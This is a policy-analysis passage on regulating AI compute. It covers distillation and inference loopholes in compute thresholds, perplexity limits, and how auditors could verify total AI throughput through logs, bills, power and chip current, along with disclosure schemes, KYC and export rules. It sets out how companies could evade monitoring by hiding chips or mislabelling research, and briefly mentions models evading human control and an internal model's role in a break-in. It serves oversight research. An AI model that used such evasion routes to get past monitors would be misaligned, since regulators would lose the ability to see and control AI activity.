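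If the method works, the finished model is both capable and cheap to run, so a high running cost no longer limits the danger. The developer can deploy many copies, and a thief gains much more from stealing the model. The EU total includes the inference used to build the model. But Ord points out that the Act's oversight begins only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a developer could go through several generations privately before any duty applied. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis that reads the Act more broadly, as covering systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what those duties mean for inference.

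Distillation could also let developers avoid training-compute thresholds. A company could train a large teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller student. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the student can match its teacher with up to ten times less computation. If training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, training the student took 5 × 10²⁴ and generating the answers took another 10²⁴, the student's total would be 6 × 10²⁴, which is under the EU threshold. They find nothing in the Act that counts the teacher's own training toward the student's total. Their simplest remedy is to regulate the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold. New York's legislature took a similar approach in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5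 million.

### Adding inference to the count

Pistillo and Villalobos would also convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP of inference, but its developer uses 10¹⁵. They describe this as three extra orders of magnitude, although it is four. Three would be worth about two orders of magnitude of training compute, which puts the model at the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP, above the EU threshold. The error does not change the conclusion, because they estimate that the fourth adds little for most tasks.

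Their rule concerns the computation spent on each request. If laboratory Y ran ten times as many copies, each thinking for the usual time, its adjusted total would stay the same. Even with this reform, the trigger would measure what one instance can do with ample computation and would leave out the number of copies running.

It would also make a model's legal status depend on its settings. The same model might be below the threshold for a customer who buys short answers and above it for one who buys long ones, and the developer might not know how much inference customers add with their own scaffolds. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select per call, and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. This would give the regulator one figure per model. But an agent can make hundreds of calls during a single task, and the declared maximum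 doesn't bind people who download the weights.

Ord considers a simpler rule, which would keep the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for ordinary models and set a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models later trained to reason at length. When Ord suggested this, it added a second category to a simple system, but leading developers now routinely train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would in practice become the main one. That may be reasonable for a light duty such as notification, but not for expensive safeguards.

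Regulators could instead rely on capability tests. Ord notes that the EU Act already allows the Commission to designate models by their capabilities, while California would have to change its law. Tests can account for inference directly if evaluators let models use enough inference compute. But they are a poor replacement for the initial filter, because someone first has to decide which of thousands of models are worth an expensive test, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore keep training compute as the initial filter and use capability for the decision that follows. Inference weakens this arrangement only to the extent that dangerous models fall below the compute threshold, which is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the duties it triggers light.

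### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing developers by another measure, how well their models predict text after pre-training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text, and a lower loss means better prediction.

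GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% at GPT-3.5's level to 47% at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

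One clear advantage of perplexity over a FLOP count is that it reflects better algorithms and data. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI sees its models' progress on this measure accelerating steeply in 2026. A regulator who tracked only training compute would have noticed the change only if more compute had caused it. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI R&D to more efficient use of compute and prefers perplexity for that reason. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude supports the same conclusion.

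But perplexity is no better than training compute at capturing the effects of inference. OpenAI acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), adds that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

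| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 arose entirely after pre-training and is about as large as the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Kaplan warns that capping only pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

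Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 99, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token would be 0.99 and 0.76. Judged by that measure, the first would look like GPT-3.5 and the second like a model that can solve open mathematical problems, even though they are equally skilled.

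Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion. Companies' results would still not be comparable, because each company tests on its own private code and some code is easier to predict. An outside body could keep a secret text and run every company's base model on it, but it would need access to models that companies rarely let anyone see. Kaplan prefers using several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these is an effect threshold of the kind Anthropic already uses.

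### Judging the company

Ord suggests that secrecy about the best models may strengthen the case for regulating companies instead of individual models. California partly does this through its revenue test. Revenue is easy to check, and it counts the same whether a company earned it with a heavily trained model or a lightly trained one that uses more compute at inference.

But because revenue measures sales, a well-funded laboratory could spend $2 billion a year on research, sell nothing, and avoid California's heavier duties. The test also applies only to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a rich company whose training runs all stayed below that threshold would avoid those duties too. McCandlish's figures suggest that new companies with efficient methods could realistically do this.

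A trigger based on spending on AI research and development would cover both. It would also include the cost of chips running research agents whose output never enters a training run, which every training total leaves out. If the company in the earlier fleet example went from 200,000 research copies to 2 million, its training total might not change, but its research spending would rise sharply.

Spending is a poor guide to how dangerous any one model is, and a spending threshold would miss a small group running stolen or freely available weights. A company could also record its spending on research agents as product development, just as it could relabel work under an aggregate threshold. These weaknesses matter less if crossing the spending threshold leads only to closer scrutiny, such as a duty to disclose the abilities of unreleased models and the company's plans for improving them, which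 Ord considers very valuable. Annual accounts would still be too slow on their own, because a company can reassign half its chips to research long before its accounts show the cost. The company would also have to report more often on how it uses its chips.

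## How a regulator could observe total AI throughput

Four kinds of organisation keep records that indicate how much work a company's AI systems do. The developer logs what its models process, the cloud provider bills for chips, the chip maker tracks its sales, and the power company meters electricity. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, concludes that outsiders can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, the amount and allocation of computation. But no single record covers everything, and the most detailed one is held by the developer, the company the regulator wants to check.

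### Who sees what

| Record | Chip-hours | Tokens | Copies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, once someone defines a copy | Often, from the text of the work |
| Cloud provider's bills and chip allocation | Yes | Only if the provider serves the model itself | Only if the provider serves the model itself | Little beyond the customer's identity |
| Chip maker's sales | A maximum | No | No | No |
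| Power supply | Roughly | No | No | Possibly training or inference |

According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record the tokens used in each customer request, and they count reasoning tokens separately from those in the answer. Adding up one provider's records gives the total for its customers. Some providers also record which region handled a request, but not which chips processed it, so a national regulator could not use these records to prove where a computation took place.

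A cloud company that rents out servers knows how many chips each customer has and for how long. It can count tokens only when it serves the model itself, as Amazon does with other developers' models, because otherwise the customer's own software handles them. Its bills may also include idle reserved chips, and a regulator can't tell from chip-hours how many copies of a model ran.

Sales records set an upper limit on throughput. A company that owns 100,000 chips can get at most 33.6 million chip-hours from them in two weeks. The chip maker cannot tell whether the chips are running, or who uses them if the buyer rents them out. Governments already use sales counts in export control. A US rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) capped shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the number shipped for use in the United States.

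A regulator can also check throughput through electricity use, which can be measured without relying on the developer's software. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts when busy. Then 100,000 busy chips would draw 150 megawatts. If the company declared that only 60,000 of them were busy, the meter should read somewhat more than 90 megawatts, since idle chips use some power too, and the company would need to explain a reading of 150 megawatts.

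The current a chip draws may also give some indication of what it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, while it trained models, ran them or sat idle. Kimpson then built a detector using only recordings of the GPU running models or sitting idle, which counted as permitted in the test. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. It needs an honest recording of permitted work, and could miss hidden training without one.

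The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the rate held and each of 100,000 chips had such a monitor, there would be more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test also treated all inference as permitted, which is a more basic limitation for counting total throughput. A fleet of research agents and a customer chatbot both run on inference, so the test provides no evidence that the detector could tell them apart.

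### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on November 17, is the most detailed proposal for combining these records. Under the proposal, which no law requires companies to follow, AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computation, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

The company would first log every workload. Suppose an employee asks an agent to test ten changes to a training program. The log would record the agent's session as internal inference, with the user, the model, the tokens, the type of chip, the hours used and a transcript. It would also link the session to the ten jobs the agent started. Each job would have its own entry, with the code, the data and a link back to the agent. An auditor judging a fleet could use these links to follow one request through all the agents and experiments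 that came from it. Customer workloads and misuse-monitoring systems would have similar entries.

Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion ratio can change the result. If research uses 10,000 hours on a new chip and customers use 20,000 hours on H100s, research accounts for 50% of the total when the new chip counts as two H100s, but 60% when it counts as three. Both ratios could be defended, since a new chip may speed up some kinds of work more than others. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to publish their ratios.

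The company would then sort the work into "capabilities" research and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and any internal inference that serves these purposes. Work that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define the boundary sharply, but they think its exact position matters little as long as a company cannot greatly improve its models with work that falls outside the capabilities category.

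In August, AI Futures Project had proposed a way to avoid part of this judgement. Under its proposal, companies would publish the code and results of everything they counted as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company would then have less reason to hide capabilities work in that category, because competitors could read it.

The company also has to estimate how much of its computation was idle, including spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give this example of the resulting split:

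| Use | Share of computation |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% |

Dean and Larsen describe the last category as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is counted separately. Adding it to the 64% brings capabilities work to 66%.

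The example does not show how the capabilities share was divided between research agents and training runs or experiments. A company could move chips from training to agents, and so run many more copies, without changing the published figure. The change would appear in the underlying log, so a regulator that wants to count agents would need access to the log or a more detailed disclosure.

Each company would publish its split every two weeks, along with its methods, possible mistakes, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be selected. If 10% of the computation outside that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance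 would fall to about 45%, although repeated samples would raise it. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong incentives to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even with those incentives. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

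A 6% error matters more when the regulator is checking a smaller share of a company's computation. It would hardly matter if the company spent 66% of its computation on capabilities. But in the earlier example fleet, research used 5% of the 100,000 chips, and each chip ran 40 copies. An error of 6% of all computation would be 6,000 chips, enough to run 240,000 copies, which is more than the 200,000 research copies the regulator wanted to count. If the 6% applied only to the research share, the error would be 12,000 copies.

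### Detecting a false report

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor has to determine both whether the computation they can see follows the claimed split and whether the company has more computation that they cannot see. A perfect log of 90,000 chips is little help if the company is using another 10,000 that are not logged.

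The auditor can approach the second question by comparing the chip-hours a company was billed for with the chip-hours it accounts for. Suppose that over two weeks the cloud provider bills a company for 33.6 million chip-hours. The company's log accounts for 30 million, and the company reports another 2.4 million as idle. That leaves 1.2 million chip-hours, or 3.6% of the total, unexplained. A fault in the logging software might explain the gap, but that many chip-hours could also run about 143,000 agents around the clock for the two weeks, at 40 agents per chip. The auditor could then use power readings to check whether the chips reported as idle were in fact idle.

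Comparing records works best when different organisations keep them. A developer that owns its data centres writes both its own logs and the records that would otherwise come from a cloud provider. Google also designs many of its own chips, so an auditor would need more evidence from the manufacturers and power companies that supply it. Those suppliers' records contain much less information about what the chips did.

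The first question takes more labour because someone has to inspect the work itself. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace took about two and a half people eleven weeks, whereas fortnightly reporting would give auditors at most two weeks for each round unless they checked only samples. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This should affect counting chip-hours less than testing models, but sorting research by purpose is more exposed because new research methods may not fit the old categories.

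Penalties matter as well as detection. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then later move them to financial statements or another channel with serious liability for false reports. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company that spends billions on chips. Dean and Larsen also expect that a chief executive and board who might be liable for a false figure would check their own staff more carefully. But Dean and Larsen recognise that executives might lie, employees might hide work from executives, and a company might arrange its work to look good under the definitions without lying outright.

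### The twenty-mechanism taxonomy

Much of the technology for observing inference already exists, although companies mostly built it for billing and security. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, assessed twenty mechanisms for overseeing inference. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the evidence is reliable, and seven enforce limits. The paper rates each one on a four-point scale:

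| Rating | Meaning | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integration or expansion, taking roughly 2 to 3 years | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Important components are missing, with roughly 5 to 10 years of work left | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic concept | 1 |

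The fifteen include counting tokens, identifying account holders, tracing requests and limiting how fast a customer can use a model. "Deployable" describes only the underlying technology, not whether a regulator could rely on it. A provider's token counter may work perfectly for billing, but a regulator would still have no proof that the provider passed on every record.

The less mature mechanisms would help most with the hard parts of this problem. Workload classification, which would infer the type of work from which parts of a model a request activates, is rated near-term, and none of the providers offers it to customers. Running inference inside a sealed environment that can prove which software it contains is also rated near-term. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer still need years of research because they take too much computation. Tracking the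 energy use and cost of each request for oversight is speculative.

The paper also considers who might try to defeat each mechanism, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer that trains a model, the deployer that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. Against a highly capable state-level deployer, seventeen are inadequate and three offer partial protection: the sealed environment, digital signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on the rate of use. A state can run models on its own servers, where most of the mechanisms have no effect.

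A regulator counting an AI company's fleet would worry more about the company misreporting its own work than about its users. Even against a deployer of medium capability, only the sealed environment and the digital signatures are rated adequate, and the sealed environment's rating assumes that providers build it into their services. The fifteen available mechanisms are therefore much more useful for regulating honest companies than for catching dishonest ones.

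The ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater independently assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed on five. The second rater was one step more cautious about the other two, signatures on agents' actions and monitoring of a model's written reasoning. If the second rater is right, thirteen mechanisms are currently deployable instead of fifteen.

The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. This score penalises small disagreements less than large ones, and it falls to 0.53 when all disagreements count equally. The paper warns against reading much into a sample of seven.

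### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. Several researchers have proposed similar know-your-customer rules for cloud providers, who would have to identify large customers, keep records of their use and report some of it to the government.

These rules suit long training runs. A customer that wants thousands of chips for ten weeks has to negotiate a large contract, so the provider can spend several days investigating the customer's owners and plans. If the job later looks different from what the customer described, the provider knows whom to ask.

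Inference often arrives as millions of small requests, too many to check by hand, and many of them come from other programs. The account holder may also be a business that has built the model into its own product, in which case the provider doesn't know who the final user is. A very large customer would still be easy to notice. The 200,000 research copies in the example need about 5,000 chips, and a company that rented all those chips from one provider would look much like a training customer. The same work is harder to recognise as one fleet when it passes through many accounts, because each provider may see only a small part of it.

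AI providers' current identity checks are usually less thorough than a bank's. Providers authenticate an account and can trace its requests, but they do not necessarily establish who owns the customer. Anthropic, for example, collects identity documents only in certain circumstances.

Export controls already impose some stronger duties. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required recipients of certain chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. In November the United States went further by requiring exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in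 Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says the aim is to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries.

The rule took effect on November 19 and applies above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by dividing chips among several buildings.

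This limit is closer to an aggregate threshold than the training-compute triggers in AI laws are, because it adds up capacity across a fleet of chips. But whether it applies depends on who the customer is, and it counts idle chips the same as busy ones. An American company could run any number of research agents in its own data centres without a licence under this rule.

### What the law allows regulators to ask about internal deployment

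Internal deployment is the largest gap for anyone concerned about automated AI research. Model copies doing this research may never serve a customer, so customer bills and identity checks won't reveal them. Internal models can also cause harm outside the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

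SB 53 gives California some information about how companies use their own models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. The developer's safety framework must also explain how it manages such risks, including the risk that a model evades human control. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it does not require companies to report chip-hours, tokens or the number of copies, so a summary could describe the risk from a research fleet without giving the fleet's size.

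In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as combining company disclosure with government verification, and report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They think California still needs to get better at evaluating companies' claims and to prepare for fully automated AI research. A regular report on research computation would help with both, but California would probably have to add it to the law or persuade companies to provide it voluntarily.

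The EU AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers to request documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model when it needs them to check compliance. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information or supplying false or misleading answers. The Code of Practice already asks developers to consider inference compute, so the Commission could reasonably argue that it needs figures on it in a particular case. The Act does not require companies to report total inference regularly.

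Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model that a company never sells. Andrš argues that the Act may still apply. Recital 97 gives this view some support, because it exempts a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build the company's next product might count as essential. But the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a company could argue that this exclusion covers its research agents.

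| Measure | Status | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | The company's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| EU AI Act | In force, with a disputed reach over models used only internally | Information the Commission needs to check compliance, on request |
| US export rule on remote access | In force | Large amounts of chip capacity that data centres provide to certain foreign companies |
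| General know-your-customer duty for AI computing | Proposal | Who the large customers are and how much computation they rent |
| Dean and Larsen's disclosures | Proposal | How each company divides its computation, every two weeks |

### Open weights on private hardware

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without sending anything back to the developer. A cloud provider can still count the hours if they rent chips, but if they own the chips, the only outside records may be the original sale and the electricity bill. *Beyond Training* finds no shared way to monitor a model that runs on a private machine without a network supervisor, and concludes that any oversight would have to act on the chips. Networks that split one request among computers in several countries make monitoring harder still, because each operator handles only a fragment of the work.

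How much this gap matters depends on which danger the threshold is for. A few private servers can run enough copies of a model for a cyberattack, and nobody would notice them in national figures on chip sales or power. A research fleet of 200,000 copies of the same model, which could speed up AI research, would need thousands of chips and several megawatts of electricity, so its owner would have difficulty hiding it completely. A regulator might therefore detect such a fleet even without access to anyone's logs.

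A state could conceal a fleet more easily, because it could control the data centre, the power company and the records of both. Detecting the fleet would depend more on tracking chip exports, on intelligence work or on an agreement that allowed foreign inspectors onto the site.

### Privacy

A regulator can add up chip-hours and tokens without reading anyone's messages. Learning the purpose of the work is more intrusive. A request to "make this program faster" could concern a shop's website or the software that trains the next model, and the regulator may be able to tell only by reading the surrounding conversation. *Beyond Training* compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications, and notes that nobody has settled how much of this monitoring existing privacy laws would permit.

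Providers also delete much of the evidence. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider keeps none of their text. An auditor who came once a year would find the token totals but little of the content needed to check how the company had classified them. This is a practical reason for frequent audits like those Dean and Larsen propose. Their scheme would not log transcripts from customers with zero-retention agreements, so auditors would have to judge that work from other information, such as the account and token volume.

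Technical designs are meant to reduce this conflict. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* puts user privacy first among the most important properties of its proposed system. A sealed computing environment could in principle confirm which model ran and how much work it did without revealing what the user wrote. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon do not yet offer this for ordinary requests to their models.

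A regulator concerned mainly with automated AI research could also limit the problem by inspecting internal work in detail and collecting only totals for customers. Most of the sensitive text inspected would then belong to the company and its employees. Auditors would still need to check some customer accounts because, as Lifland points out, a company could run research through an external service and then use the results internally.
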